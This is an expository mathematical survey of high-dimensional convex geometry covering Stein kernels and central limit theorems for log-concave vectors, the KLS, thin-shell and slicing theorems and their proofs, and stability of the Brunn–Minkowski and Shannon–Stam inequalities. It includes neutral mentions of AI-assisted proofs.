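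The 2020 theorem still gives a better bound on the number of bad directions. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the root mean square shows only that d(θ) exceeds sC/n for at most a fraction 1/s² of directions. Bobkov and colleagues proved that d(θ) exceeds r·C·C_P·(log n)/n for at most a fraction 2e^(−√r). For a distance of 1/√n, the first bound is of order 1/n, while the second, given KLS, is smaller than every fixed power of 1/n for large n. They assume a Poincaré inequality partly to avoid technicalities and partly to include measures without symmetry, so KLS may not be essential here either.

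The Wasserstein distance W_1 between two distributions is the smallest mean of |U − V| over all ways of pairing a random point U of one with a random point V of the other. W_2 is the smallest root mean square of |U − V| over the same pairings. On the line, W_1 is also the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

*The Optimal Rate in the Averaged Random-Marginal Central Limit Theorem* (Hu, August 2026) proves that the average of W_1 over directions is at most C/n, and that centred exponentials attain this order. The mean of |X|² is exactly n, so the first-order effect of its fluctuations cancels and leaves an error of order 1/n. A crude estimate would give only 1/√n, because |X|²/n typically differs from 1 by that order. Hu bounds the variation between directions using Letwin's inequality for general quadratic forms.

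### Sums of independent copies

Instead of projecting one random vector, we can add many. Let X_1, …, X_N be independent copies of X, and let S_N = (X_1 + … + X_N)/√N. This is again an isotropic vector in n dimensions, and it becomes Gaussian as N grows. Courtade, Fathi and Pananjady (2017), in *Existence of Stein Kernels under a Spectral Gap, and Discrepancy Bounds*, proved that

W_2(S_N, G)² ≤ (C_P − 1)·n/N,

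where G is a standard Gaussian vector. With C_P ≤ 25 the right side is at most 24n/N.

Their proof uses Stein kernels. A Stein kernel of μ is a matrix-valued function τ such that

E⟨X, g(X)⟩ = E⟨τ(X), ∇g(X)⟩ for every smooth vector field g.

The identity matrix is a Stein kernel only for the standard Gaussian, so the mean of |τ − Id|² measures how far μ is from Gaussian. In one dimension, this mean is 1 for the centred exponential, whose kernel is τ(x) = x + 1, and 0.2 for the uniform distribution on [−√3, √3], whose kernel is τ(x) = (3 − x²)/2.

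To find a kernel in n dimensions, minimize

½E|∇g|² − E⟨X, g(X)⟩

over vector fields g with mean zero. The Poincaré inequality ensures that a minimum exists, and setting the derivative to zero there shows that τ = ∇g is a Stein kernel. Putting g itself into the defining identity gives

E|τ|² = E⟨X, g(X)⟩ ≤ √(n·E|g|²) ≤ √(n·C_P·E|τ|²),

and hence E|τ|² ≤ C_P·n. Since the mean of τ is the identity matrix, E|τ − Id|² ≤ (C_P − 1)·n.

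Averaging τ(X_1), …, τ(X_N) and taking the conditional mean given S_N gives a Stein kernel for the sum S_N. The deviations τ(X_i) − Id are independent and have mean zero, so averaging divides their mean square by N. A theorem of Ledoux, Nourdin and Peccati then bounds W_2² by the resulting mean square.

For n = 10,000 and N = 1,000,000, the bound gives W_2² ≤ 0.24. We can therefore pair S_N with a Gaussian vector so that their root-mean-square distance is at most 0.49, while each has length about 100. Relative to this length, the error is at most √(24/N) for every n.

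For log-concave measures there is a better bound that does not need KLS. The matrix H from the proof of the sharp thin-shell theorem, viewed as a function of X, is also a Stein kernel. Using it in place of ∇g, with the bound E|H|² ≤ 2n from that proof, gives

W_2(S_N, G)² ≤ n/N.

In the example, the distance is then at most 0.1. For centred exponentials, the sum in each coordinate has a gamma distribution. Comparing its quantiles with Gaussian ones gives W_2² ≈ 2n/(9N) for large N, or a distance of about 0.047 in the example, so the bound n/N on W_2² is within a factor of 4.5 of the best possible. The distance decreases like 1/√N rather than 1/N because the summands have equal weights, so their skewness does not cancel.

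### The inner product of two random vectors

Jiang, Lee and Vempala (2019), in *A Generalized Central Limit Conjecture for Convex Bodies*, replaced the random direction by a second random point. If X and Y are independent, isotropic and log-concave, ⟨X, Y⟩ has mean zero and variance n. They conjectured that

W_2(⟨X, Y⟩, N(0, n)) ≤ C,

where N(0, n) is the Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance. The trivial bound is of order √n.

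They also showed that the conjecture is nearly equivalent to KLS. If W_2 is at most of order n^(1/2−ε) for all such pairs, then ψ_n is at most of order n^(1/4−ε/2+δ) for every δ > 0. Conversely, a bound on ψ_n gives a bound on W_2 with a similar loss. The third moment of ⟨X, Y⟩ connects the two conjectures. It equals |T|² when Y is an independent copy of X. A Gaussian has third moment zero, so if ⟨X, Y⟩ is close to Gaussian, |T|² must be small. Up to logarithmic factors, Jiang and colleagues bounded ψ_n² by the largest possible value of |T|²/n.

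Given KLS, their theorem shows only that W_2 grows more slowly than any positive power of n. This does not prove the conjecture, because of the loss of n^δ.

The conjecture is now settled, and the proof came a month before KLS. Liu (2026), in *Stein Kernels and Normal Approximation for Log-Concave Bilinear Forms*, proved in September 2026 that W_2² ≤ 20, using Letwin's estimates. Write S = ⟨X, Y⟩, let H be the same Stein kernel evaluated at Y, and let Q = ⟨HX, X⟩. Integrating by parts in Y gives

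E[S·g(S)] = E[Q·g′(S)]

for every smooth function g on the line. The conditional mean of Q given S is therefore a Stein kernel for S, and for a Gaussian of variance n it would be the constant n.

It remains to bound the variance of Q. With Y fixed, Letwin's inequality bounds the variance over X by 8|H|², whose mean is at most 16n. The mean of Q over X is the trace of H, and Liu shows that this trace has variance at most 4n, so the variance of Q is at most 20n. Rescaling S to variance one divides this bound by n², which gives W_2(S/√n, Z)² ≤ 20/n, or W_2² ≤ 20 for S itself.

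In 10,000 dimensions, ⟨X, Y⟩ has standard deviation 100 and is within about 4.5 of a Gaussian variable in root mean square. If X and Y both have centred exponential coordinates, W_2² tends to 8/9, so the best constant in the bound on W_2² lies between 8/9 and 20.

Liu's theorem does not imply KLS, since it concerns only functions of the form ⟨X, Y⟩. The theorem extends to ⟨X, BY⟩ for a matrix B, and the bound for the rescaled variable is then 20 divided by the effective dimension of BᵀB. If B has rank one, the effective dimension is 1 and ⟨X, BY⟩ is a product of two independent variables, which need not be close to Gaussian.

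### Projections onto many dimensions

Klartag's 2007 theorem also covers projections onto k-dimensional subspaces. For most subspaces, the probability that the projection of X lies in any given set is within ε of the Gaussian probability, if k is at most cε²·log n/log log n. Eldan and Klartag later extended this to k = n^c for a small universal constant c, and showed that the ratio of the projection's density to the Gaussian density is close to one in most of the subspace.

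Klartag compares this with Dvoretzky's theorem on the shape of projected bodies. Typical k-dimensional projections of a convex body are nearly round, in suitable coordinates, when k is at most of order log n, and this order is the best possible in general. The projections can therefore have a nearly Gaussian distribution of mass in far higher dimensions than those in which their outlines are nearly round.

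In Wasserstein distance, the Stein kernel H gives a simple estimate. Restricting H to a subspace E produces a Stein kernel for the projection of X onto E. Averaging over all k-dimensional subspaces, with the bounds E|H − Id|² ≤ n and Var(Tr H) ≤ 4n, gives

the average of W_2(projection of X, Gaussian on E)² ≤ k(k + 5)/n.

For k = 10 and n = 10,000, the root mean square distance is at most 0.12, while a typical projected point has length about √k ≈ 3.2. The distance is small compared with √k whenever k is much smaller than n.

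Requiring the probabilities of all sets to agree is stricter, and typical k-dimensional projections of the exponential product are far from meeting this requirement when k is much larger than n^(2/3). For such a projection, the third-moment array T_E satisfies |T_E|² ≈ 4k³/n². The cubic Hermite polynomial with coefficients T_E, divided by |T_E|, has mean zero under the Gaussian and mean |T_E| under the projected measure. Its variance is bounded under both measures, because the KLS theorem bounds the variance by 25 times the mean squared gradient, and Letwin's inequality bounds the latter. For k this large, the two means are therefore many standard deviations apart, so some sets have very different probabilities under the two measures.

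## What does KLS have to do with Bourgain's slicing problem?

KLS implies the slicing theorem, which says that every convex body of volume one, in any dimension n, has a hyperplane section whose (n−1)-dimensional volume is at least a universal constant. Jean Bourgain raised the question in the 1980s while studying maximal functions. Klartag and Lehec proved the theorem in December 2024, 22 months before anyone proved KLS, and the best constants known today come from arguments that don't need KLS either.

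### One number for all the slices

The isotropic constant of a convex body K is

L_K = det(Cov K)^(1/(2n)) / |K|^(1/n),

where Cov K is the covariance matrix of the uniform measure on K and |K| is the volume. An invertible linear map changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so L_K doesn't depend on how one stretches the body. If K is isotropic, the determinant is 1 and L_K = |K|^(−1/n). An upper bound on L_K therefore means that an isotropic convex body cannot have too little volume. Without convexity this fails, because a spherical shell of radius about √n is isotropic and its volume tends to zero as it gets thinner.

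The slicing theorem is equivalent to the bound L_K ≤ C. If K has volume one, the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of Cov K is L_K², so the variance σ² in some direction θ is at most L_K². The volume of the slice perpendicular to θ through the median equals the density of ⟨X, θ⟩ at the median. By the earlier estimate for flat cuts, this density is at least 1/(2√3·σ), so the slice has volume at least about 0.29/L_K.

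Conversely, suppose every convex body of volume one has a slice of volume at least c. An isotropic body K, rescaled to volume one, has variance L_K² in every direction. A log-concave density with standard deviation σ is at most 1/σ, with equality for the exponential density. Therefore no slice is larger than 1/L_K, so L_K ≤ 1/c.

For a rescaled isotropic body, the choice of direction hardly matters. Klartag, in *Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound*, notes that the volumes of any two slices through the centroid differ by a factor of at most √6. In high dimensions, the three standard bodies have these values:

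| Body, rescaled to volume one | L_K | Central slice parallel to a face | Central slice in a typical direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball | 1/√(2πe) ≈ 0.242 | none | √e ≈ 1.65 |
| Cube | 1/√12 ≈ 0.289 | 1 | √(6/π) ≈ 1.38 |
| Regular simplex | 1/e ≈ 0.368 | 1 | e/√(2π) ≈ 1.08 |

The ball has the smallest isotropic constant of all convex bodies in its dimension. The hard part was to show that no convex body has a very large one.

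### From KLS down to slicing

Bizeul and colleagues describe KLS, the thin-shell theorem and slicing as a hierarchy, with KLS the strongest. The thin-shell theorem implies slicing because L_K is at most a universal constant times the width of the thin shell, as Eldan and Klartag showed in 2011.

For years, most progress on slicing came from bounds on ψ_n. Bourgain proved a bound on L_K of order n^(1/4)·log n, and Klartag removed the logarithm in 2006 using exponential tilts. The next improvement came from Chen's 2020 bound on ψ_n. Later bounds on ψ_n, down to Klartag's √(log n), also applied to L_K.

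Eldan and Klartag's step uses a deep fact about volumes, the reverse Santaló inequality of Bourgain and Vitali Milman. The polar body K° of a convex body K with the origin inside it is the set of points y for which ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 1 for every x in K. Enlarging K shrinks K°. For symmetric bodies (those that contain −x whenever they contain x), the inequality says that the two can't both be small:

|K|·|K°| ≥ c^n·|B|²,

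where B is the unit ball. Much of the later work on slicing was about whether a proof could do without this inequality and its close relatives.

### Entropy jumps

Keith Ball and Van Hoang Nguyen found a more direct route from KLS to slicing in 2012. It uses the differential entropy S(X) = −E log ρ(X), where ρ is the density of X. For a uniform point of K the entropy is log|K|, which equals −n·log L_K if K is isotropic. Among all random vectors with identity covariance, the standard Gaussian G has the largest entropy, (n/2)·log(2πe). The deficit

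D(X) = S(G) − S(X) = n·log(√(2πe)·L_K)

therefore measures how large L_K is, and slicing says that D(X) is at most a constant times n.

Let Y be an independent copy of X, and let U = (X − Y)/√2, which is again isotropic and log-concave. By the Shannon–Stam inequality, U has at least as much entropy as X. The increase S(U) − S(X) is the entropy jump. (The usual definition has X + Y. The argument below works for both, and the difference makes one step easier.)

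Log-concavity limits the size of the jump. The density of X − Y at zero is E ρ(X), which is at least e^(−S(X)) by Jensen's inequality. The entropy of a log-concave density in n dimensions is at most n minus the logarithm of its largest value, with equality for exponentials. So X − Y has entropy at most n + S(X). Dividing by √2 lowers the entropy by (n/2)·log 2, which leaves

S(U) − S(X) ≤ (1 − ½·log 2)·n ≈ 0.65n.

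A spectral gap, on the other hand, makes the jump at least a fixed fraction of the deficit:

S(U) − S(X) ≥ D(X) / (4(1 + C_P)).

The proof follows X as it gradually becomes Gaussian. Ball, Franck Barthe and Assaf Naor introduced this technique, which Racz (2016) presents in *Entropic central limit theorems and a proof of the fundamental limits*. Let X_t = e^(−t)X + √(1 − e^(−2t))·G, with G independent of X, and define U_t from U in the same way. The entropy of X_t grows at the rate J(X_t) − n, where J(X_t) is the Fisher information, the mean of |∇log ρ|² for its density ρ. The jump is therefore the integral of J(X_t) − J(U_t) over all t.

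Differentiating again brings in the Hessian M of −log ρ. If Q is the mean of |M|², then J falls at the rate 2(Q − J). The Hessian of −log of the density of U is at most the conditional mean of ½(M(X) + M(Y)) given U, and it is nonnegative because U is log-concave. Squaring and averaging gives

Q(U) ≤ ½·Q(X) + ½·|E M|², and so Q(X) − Q(U) ≥ ½·E|M − E M|².

The right-hand side is zero only if M is constant, which means that X is Gaussian. The Poincaré inequality turns this into a quantitative statement. The rows of M are the gradients of the components of −∇log ρ. Subtract from each component the linear function with the same average gradient, and apply the Poincaré inequality to what remains. This gives

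|E M|² − J ≤ C_P·E|M − E M|².

Adding E|M − E M|² = Q − |E M|² to both sides gives Q − J ≤ (1 + C_P)·E|M − E M|². Hence Q(X) − Q(U) ≥ (Q(X) − J(X))/(2(1 + C_P)). Adding Gaussian noise in this way never raises C_P above its original value, so the same estimate holds at every time t. Integrating this estimate twice over time loses another factor of 2 and gives the lower bound on the jump.

The two bounds on the jump together give D(X) ≤ 2.62·(1 + C_P)·n, or

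L_K ≤ e^(2.62(1 + C_P)) / √(2πe).

With C_P = 25, the right-hand side is about 10^29. Even C_P = 4, the best constant one could hope for in KLS, would give more than 100,000. Because C_P appears in the exponent, this route also needed KLS in full. Letwin's bound, under which C_P grows at most like √(log n), would give only e^(C√(log n)), which grows faster than any power of log n. Eldan and Klartag's implication loses far less.

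### The proofs of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 Guan proved that L_K is at most of order log log n, using a new bound on the covariance A_t of the measure μ_t in stochastic localization. Klartag and Lehec used the covariance bound the same month to remove the dependence on dimension, and later adapted Guan's technique for their thin-shell proof.

They combined it with two other tools, one of which is a set of stability estimates for the Shannon–Stam inequality by Eldan and Dan Mikulincer. These estimates quantify how much entropy a vector must gain if it is far from Gaussian. So the first proof of slicing also used a form of the entropy jump, but without a Poincaré inequality for the original measure.

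The other tool is Vitali Milman's 1986 theory of M-ellipsoids. Every convex body K can be covered by at most C^n translated copies of some ellipsoid of the same volume, called an M-ellipsoid. This is a small number in high dimensions, since even covering a ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^n of them. Klartag and Lehec point out that slicing strengthens Milman's theorem. If K is isotropic and D is a centred ball of the same volume, then at most exp(C·n·L_K) copies of D cover K. Once L_K is bounded, a ball is therefore an M-ellipsoid for every isotropic body.

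Bizeul gave a second proof in January 2025, again with stochastic localization and Guan's bound, through small-ball estimates. Slicing easily implies a small-ball estimate. If K is isotropic, the probability that |X| ≤ ε√n is at most the volume of the ball of radius ε√n divided by |K|, so

P(|X| ≤ ε√n) ≤ (√(2πe)·ε·L_K)^n.

Bizeul worked in the opposite order, first proving an exponentially small bound on this probability and then deducing slicing from a theorem of Nikos Dafnis and Grigoris Paouris. Their theorem relies on M-ellipsoids, so Bizeul's proof does too.

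In his slides, Klartag describes the numerical constants from the first proof as very large. The thin-shell theorem gave a third route in July 2025, through Eldan and Klartag's implication, which relies on the reverse Santaló inequality.

### A proof without randomness

*A Deterministic Proof of the Slicing Theorem* (Brazitikos, August 2026) removes both stochastic localization and M-ellipsoids from the proof. The proof starts from a symmetric isotropic log-concave measure and multiplies its density by e^(−t|x|²/2), as Brazitikos and Milman do in their small-ball proof. This gives the measure curvature at least t, but its covariance might collapse in most directions.

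If λ_1, …, λ_n are the eigenvalues of the new covariance, Brazitikos follows the sum

Φ(t) = Σ_i (√(1 + λ_i) − 1),

which starts at (√2 − 1)n, or about 0.41n. The square root suits Klartag's inequality C_P ≤ √(‖Σ‖/a), which bounds the speed at which Φ changes. On the directions where the eigenvalues are of size s, differentiating the square root gives a factor of order 1/√s, and Klartag's inequality gives √(s/t), so s cancels. The result is

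|Φ′(t)| ≤ C·n·t^(−3/4).

This is infinite at t = 0 but has a finite integral, so Φ is still at least half its starting value at some small universal time t_0. By the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, no eigenvalue exceeds 1/t_0, so a fixed fraction of them are still above a universal constant.

The next step is to project the tilted measure onto those directions. Curvature gives the projected measure Gaussian concentration, so a random point is at distance at least c√n from the origin except with probability e^(−cn). Inside a ball of radius ε√n, with ε small enough, removing the factor e^(−t_0|x|²/2) raises probabilities too little to undo this bound. This proves the small-ball estimate for symmetric measures. For a general X, Brazitikos applies the estimate to (X − X′)/√2, where X′ is an independent copy of X. If |X| and |X′| are both small, so is |X − X′|, so the estimate bounds the square of the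 probability that |X| is small.

The Dafnis–Paouris theorem would finish the proof here, but it would bring back M-ellipsoids. Brazitikos instead builds a new symmetric body R out of the moments of K. The farthest that R reaches in the direction of a unit vector u is the square root of

1 + Σ_p p·(E|⟨X, u⟩|^p)^(2/p),

where p runs over 4, 8, 16, … up to a small multiple of n. The moments never exceed the farthest reach of K in the direction u or −u. It follows that R fits inside C√n times the smallest convex set containing K and −K, whose volume is at most 4^n·|K|. If |R|^(1/n) is at least c√n, then |K|^(1/n) is at least a universal constant.

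The small-ball estimate is used in a lower bound on the Hessian of half the squared reach, as a function of u. For each p, the corresponding term curves strongly in all but about Cp directions. If it failed to curve strongly in r directions, the projection of X onto those directions would lie in a small ball with probability at least e^(−Cp). By the small-ball estimate, this probability is at most e^(−cr), so r is at most of order p. Combining all values of p shows that the i-th smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least c·i², so the determinant is at least (cn²)^n.

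A change of variables between R and its polar then gives |R°| ≤ (C/n²)^n·|R|. By the reverse Santaló inequality, R and R° can't both be small, so |R|^(1/n) ≥ c√n, which completes the proof. This inequality is the only deep geometric result the proof uses, and Brazitikos notes that it has a purely convex-geometric proof.

### A proof with an explicit constant

In November 2026 Klartag and Lehec published a much shorter proof that needs neither M-ellipsoids nor the reverse Santaló inequality. It gives

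L_K ≤ √(5/π) ≈ 1.26

for every convex body in every dimension. The proof returns to the observer who sees the path θ_t = tX + W_t of a hidden point X in an isotropic body K. Let a_t be the observer's best guess of X at time t, which is the mean of μ_t.

The guess lies in K because K is convex. Among all distributions on K the uniform one has the largest entropy, so S(a_t) ≤ log|K|. A guess that is spread out enough therefore forces K to have a large volume. As a function of θ_t, the guess is smooth and one-to-one, and its derivative is the covariance matrix A_t. Changing variables gives

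S(a_t) = S(θ_t) + E log det A_t.

The path θ_t contains the independent noise W_t, so its entropy is at least S(W_t) = (n/2)·log(2πet). It remains to show that log det A_t doesn't fall too fast.

It starts at zero, since K is isotropic. Itô's formula shows that its mean falls at a rate equal to the mean of

Tr A_t + ½·Σ_k λ_k·|κ_3(e_k)|²,

where the λ_k and e_k are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A_t, and κ_3 is the third cumulant of μ_t after one rescales it to be isotropic. The third-cumulant bound from the proofs of KLS says that |κ_3(e_k)|² ≤ 8. The rate is therefore at most 5·E Tr A_t. The mean of Tr A_t never exceeds its starting value n, because observation reduces uncertainty on average. Putting everything together,

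log|K| ≥ (n/2)·log(2πet) − 5nt for every t > 0.

If t is very small, the observer has learned almost nothing, so the guesses stay close to the centre of K. If t is large, the subtracted term dominates. The best choice is t = 1/10, which gives |K|^(1/n) ≥ √(π/5). This proves the theorem.

Two refinements lower the constant to about 1.163. The mean of Tr A_t is in fact at most n/(1+t). One can also keep the part of S(θ_t) that comes from X, using an identity of Guo, Shamai and Verdú that relates entropy to the error of the best guess. Klartag and Lehec credit an AI agent with finding this use of the identity. The bound becomes

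L_K ≤ √((1+t)^9 / (2πet)),

and t = 1/8 is the best choice. By the argument for median slices, every convex body of volume one then has a slice of volume at least 0.248.

The proof uses the thin-shell bound for all quadratic forms, Var⟨MX, X⟩ ≤ 8|M|², but not KLS. If we used KLS instead, the Poincaré inequality with C_P = 25 would bound the same variance by 100|M|². This would replace the 5 in the proof with 51 and give L_K ≤ √(51/π) ≈ 4.03, which is far better than the bound of 10^29 from entropy jumps. But even C_P = 4 would give only 1.69, compared with √(5/π) ≈ 1.26 from the thin-shell bound, so the sharp inequality for quadratic forms is more useful for slicing than KLS.

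A better third-cumulant bound would lower the upper bound on L_K, but not enough to reach the true maximum. For the product of centred exponentials, |κ_3(u)|² is 4 rather than 8. If 4 were the right bound for every measure, the refined argument would give L_K ≤ 0.845, which is still more than twice the value for the simplex.

### The simplex has the largest isotropic constant

The sharp form of the theorem, long known as the strong slicing conjecture, says that L_K is largest for the simplex:

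L_K ≤ (n!)^(1/n) / ((n+1)^((n+1)/(2n))·√(n+2)).

The right-hand side is 0.289 in dimension one and 0.310 in dimension two, and it tends to 1/e. Chen and Klartag suggested in July 2026 that a proof might be within reach after the sharp thin-shell theorem, and they pointed to a cleaner statement behind it. For every isotropic log-concave X in n dimensions,

S(X) ≥ n,

with equality for the product of centred exponentials. In terms of the deficit, this says that D(X) is at most 0.42n.

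The bound for convex bodies follows by going up one dimension. Take an isotropic body K in n dimensions and form the infinite cone of points (s, sy) with s > 0 and y in K. Put on it the density proportional to e^(−s). The total mass before rescaling is n!·|K| and the mean of s is n + 1, so the entropy is log(n!·|K|) + n + 1. The covariance matrix has determinant (n+1)^(n+1)·(n+2)^n. Making the measure isotropic subtracts half the logarithm of this determinant from the entropy. The entropy bound in dimension n + 1 then becomes

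log(n!·|K|) ≥ ½·log((n+1)^(n+1)·(n+2)^n),

which is exactly the simplex inequality, because L_K = |K|^(−1/n).

An internal OpenAI model proved the simplex inequality in *A sharp entropy bound and the simplex inequality for isotropic constants*, a preprint dated 5 October 2026 and item 101 of the company's 6 October release. Haozhou Zhang's *Sharp Minimax Gram-Determinant Asymptotics for Labelled Unit Decompositions of the Identity* (2026) reports that the preprint's main theorem also shows that equality holds only for simplices. Zhang expressed strong confidence in the proof but did not take responsibility for its correctness. Klartag and Lehec cited the preprint in November but did not assess the proof, and their own argument doesn't use it.

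The preprint was not among the early withdrawals. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) dates those to within 24 hours of the release, but Zhang consulted item 101 on 9 October, and Klartag and Lehec listed it as available in November. It is less clear whether the preprint has a machine-checked version. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete certificates in the proof checker Lean for 42% of the results in the release, but neither Zhang nor Klartag and Lehec mention one for the simplex inequality.

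Klartag showed in 2018 that the inequality also implies Mahler's conjecture for general convex bodies, which says that |K|·|K°| is at least (n+1)^(n+1)/(n!)² when the origin is at the point of K that minimizes |K°|. This is the reverse Santaló inequality with its exact constant, which in high dimensions amounts to c = e/(2π), or about 0.43. The OpenAI release contains separate papers on the Mahler conjectures. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, lists Lean files for both the general and the symmetric case.

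The simplex inequality doesn't give the exact maximum of L_K for symmetric bodies, because a simplex is not symmetric. Klartag's slides suggest that the cube may have the largest L_K among symmetric bodies, which would lower the limit from 0.368 to 0.289.

Zhang used the simplex inequality to settle Endre Makai's 1978 conjecture that every n-dimensional convex body has a linear image whose volume, divided by the n-th power of its diameter, is at least that of a regular simplex. In the plane, this means one can stretch any convex region so that its area is at least 0.433 times its squared diameter, which is the ratio for an equilateral triangle.

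Zhang's proof puts the body in isotropic position, where the variance is one in every direction. By an estimate of Ivan Izmestiev, a convex body of width w in some direction has variance at least w²/(2(n+1)(n+2)) in that direction. The diameter is therefore at most √(2(n+1)(n+2)), the edge length of the isotropic simplex. By the simplex inequality, the volume is at least that of the isotropic simplex, and dividing the two bounds gives Makai's conjecture. With Klartag and Lehec's constant of 1.163, the same argument would miss the conjectured value by a factor of about 3.2^n in high dimensions.

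## Which other theorems lose their dependence on dimension?

Among the theorems below, only the one about the entropy of sums needed the full KLS theorem to lose its dependence on dimension. Similar theorems about volumes, norms and average widths had already reached their present form by July 2026. Which result a proof needs depends on the functions whose variance it bounds. The thin-shell theorem is enough if the only such function is |x|², and Letwin's inequality is enough if the proof uses other quadratic forms.

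### Stability of the Brunn–Minkowski inequality

For two convex bodies K and T, let (K+T)/2 be the set of midpoints of all segments from a point of K to a point of T. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality says that

|(K+T)/2| ≥ √(|K|·|T|),

with equality only if T is a translate of K. For example, a unit square and a rectangle with sides 2 and 1/2 both have area 1, and their midpoints fill a rectangle of area 1.125. Let R be the left side divided by the right side. A stability theorem says how similar K and T must be if R is not much larger than one.

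The older stability theorems get worse as the dimension grows. For bodies of volume one, Figalli, Maggi and Pratelli showed that some translate of K differs from T by a set whose squared volume is at most n⁷(R − 1). In 10,000 dimensions, the bound gives no information unless R − 1 is below 4·10^(−28).

In high dimensions, the volume of two bodies' overlap is a poor measure of their similarity. For example, lengthening half the sides of a cube of volume one in 10,000 dimensions by 3.65%, and shortening the other half by the same factor, gives a box that also has volume one. Then R, the volume of the set of midpoints between points of the cube and points of the box, is about 5. If the two bodies have the same centre, their overlap has a volume of only about 10^(−78). Yet they are close together, because in coordinates where the cube is isotropic, one can move the uniform measure on the cube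 onto that on the box by shifting points by 3.6 in root mean square, compared with a typical distance of 100 from the centre.

Eldan and Klartag (2011), in *Dimensionality and the stability of the Brunn-Minkowski inequality*, therefore measured similarity by the Wasserstein distance W_2 between the two uniform measures. If K is isotropic and T has mean zero, then

W_2(K, T) ≤ C·n^(1/4)·√σ_n·R^(5/2),

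where σ_n is the width of the thin shell, the largest root mean square of |X| − √n. The best bound on σ_n at the time was of order n^(1/3), which gave n^(5/12). The thin-shell theorem makes σ_n a constant and leaves n^(1/4), which is small compared with √n.

Their proof shows why thin shell is enough. Suppose K and T have the same volume, with K at height 0 and T at height 1 in n + 1 dimensions. The slice of their convex hull at height λ is (1−λ)K + λT, and its volume is at most R² times that of K. If we pair each point x of K with a point y of T by the optimal transport map and choose a random point on the segment between them, the density of that random point is at most R² times that of a uniform point in the hull.

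Forget the height and change coordinates so that the uniform point becomes isotropic. By the sharp thin-shell theorem, its squared distance from the origin has variance at most 8n. Along the segment from x to y, the variance of the squared distance is exactly

(|x|² − |y|²)²/12 + |x − y|⁴/180.

The average of this over all pairs is at most 8nR², so the mean of |x − y|⁴ is at most 1,440·nR². Taking a square root bounds the squared Wasserstein distance by about 38·R·√n. Returning to the original coordinates multiplies this bound by at most CR⁴, which proves the theorem.

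Eldan and Klartag did not know the best power of n. For unconditional bodies, they proved a much better bound, C(R−1)^(5/2)·log n, which also tends to zero as R approaches one.

They compared the covariance matrices as well. Let s_n be the largest of 1, σ_1, …, σ_n. Given Chen's 2020 bound on ψ_n, their estimate becomes

|Cov T − Id| ≤ C(R⁵ + R·s_n·√(log n)),

where |·| is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. The thin-shell theorem removes s_n but not the logarithm. The logarithm arises because they apply the thin-shell bound in subspaces of every dimension k and add up errors of order 1/k.

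Letwin's inequality removes the logarithm too. In the argument with segments, replace |x|² by a quadratic form q(x) = ⟨Mx, x⟩. The variance along a segment is then at least (q(x) − q(y))²/12, and its average is at most 8|M|²R². The means of q(x) and q(y) therefore differ by at most √96·R·|M|. Since this holds for every symmetric M, the covariances differ by at most 9.8R in the new coordinates, and

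|Cov T − Id| ≤ C·R⁵

in the original ones, in every dimension. For the cube and the box, the left side is about 7.2.

Eldan (2012), in *Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog via a Stochastic Localization*, asked how far T can stick out of K. Suppose both bodies have volume one and mean zero, and the covariance of K is a multiple of the identity. Then for every ε > 0, all but a fraction ε of T lies within a distance δ of K. With the thin-shell bound of 2012,

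δ = C(ε)·n^(4/9+ε)·L_K·R⁵.

In the example, a typical point of the box is only about 0.14 from the cube.

The power 4/9 comes from the bound σ_n ≤ Cn^(1/3). Chen's bound made both σ_n and L_K smaller than any fixed positive power of n, so by 2020 only a factor of n^ε remained. The later theorems on thin shell, slicing and KLS do not remove this factor, because Eldan's formula contains it even when σ_n and L_K are constants. Eldan noted that the example of a cube and a truncated cube shows the result is tight up to that factor.

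### Stability of the Shannon–Stam inequality

The argument from entropy jumps to slicing used the Shannon–Stam inequality for two copies of the same vector. In general, if X and Y are independent and 0 < λ < 1, then

S(√λ·X + √(1−λ)·Y) ≥ λ·S(X) + (1−λ)·S(Y),

where S is the differential entropy. For isotropic X and Y, the two sides are equal only if both vectors are Gaussian. Call the difference between the two sides the gain. If the gain is small, one would like to conclude that X and Y are nearly Gaussian.

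This conclusion is false without some condition on the measures. Courtade, Fathi and Pananjady (2016), in *Wasserstein Stability of the Entropy Power Inequality for Log-Concave Densities*, mix two Gaussians on the line, one with weight ε and variance 1/(2ε), the other with weight 1 − ε and variance 1/(2(1−ε)). The mixture has variance one, half of it from the rare wide component. As ε tends to zero, the gain for two copies of the mixture also tends to zero, but the squared Wasserstein distance from the mixture to every centred Gaussian stays above 1/3. The fourth moment of the mixture tends to infinity, and applying the Poincaré inequality to x² shows that the Poincaré constant does too.

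Their positive result assumes curvature. If −log of each density has curvature at least η > 0, then

gain ≥ (η/2)·λ(1−λ)·(W_2(X, G_1)² + W_2(Y, G_2)² + W_2(G_1, G_2)²),

where G_1 and G_2 are the centred Gaussians that make the right side smallest. The dimension does not appear, but for a convex body η is zero and the bound is empty. Courtade and colleagues asked whether a spectral gap could replace the curvature.

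For log-concave vectors it can. Eldan and Mikulincer (2019), in *Stability of the Shannon-Stam inequality via the Föllmer process*, proved that for isotropic log-concave X and Y,

gain ≥ c·λ(1−λ)·(D(X) + D(Y))/C_P³.

Here D(X) is how far the entropy of X falls below the Gaussian maximum, and C_P is the larger of the two Poincaré constants. In 2019 the best bound on C_P was of order √n, so the guaranteed gain could shrink like n^(−3/2). With Letwin's bound on ψ_n it could still shrink like (log n)^(−3/2). The KLS theorem replaces 1/C_P³ with a constant, which is 1/15,625 if one relies on the bound C_P ≤ 25 and unspecified otherwise. By Talagrand's inequality W_2(X, G)² ≤ 2D(X), a small gain then means that X is close to the standard Gaussian G in Wasserstein distance.

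The power of C_P may not be the best possible. Ball and Nguyen's bound for two copies of one vector contains only the first power, and Eldan and Mikulincer did not know whether their own exponent was sharp. If D(X) and D(Y) are both at most 1/4, they get the first power for different vectors too:

gain ≥ λ(1−λ)·(D(X) + D(Y))/(36·C_P).

If Y is a standard Gaussian, one bound requires only a Poincaré inequality, not log-concavity. With C_P = 25 and λ = 1/2, it gives a gain of at least 4.6% of D(X).

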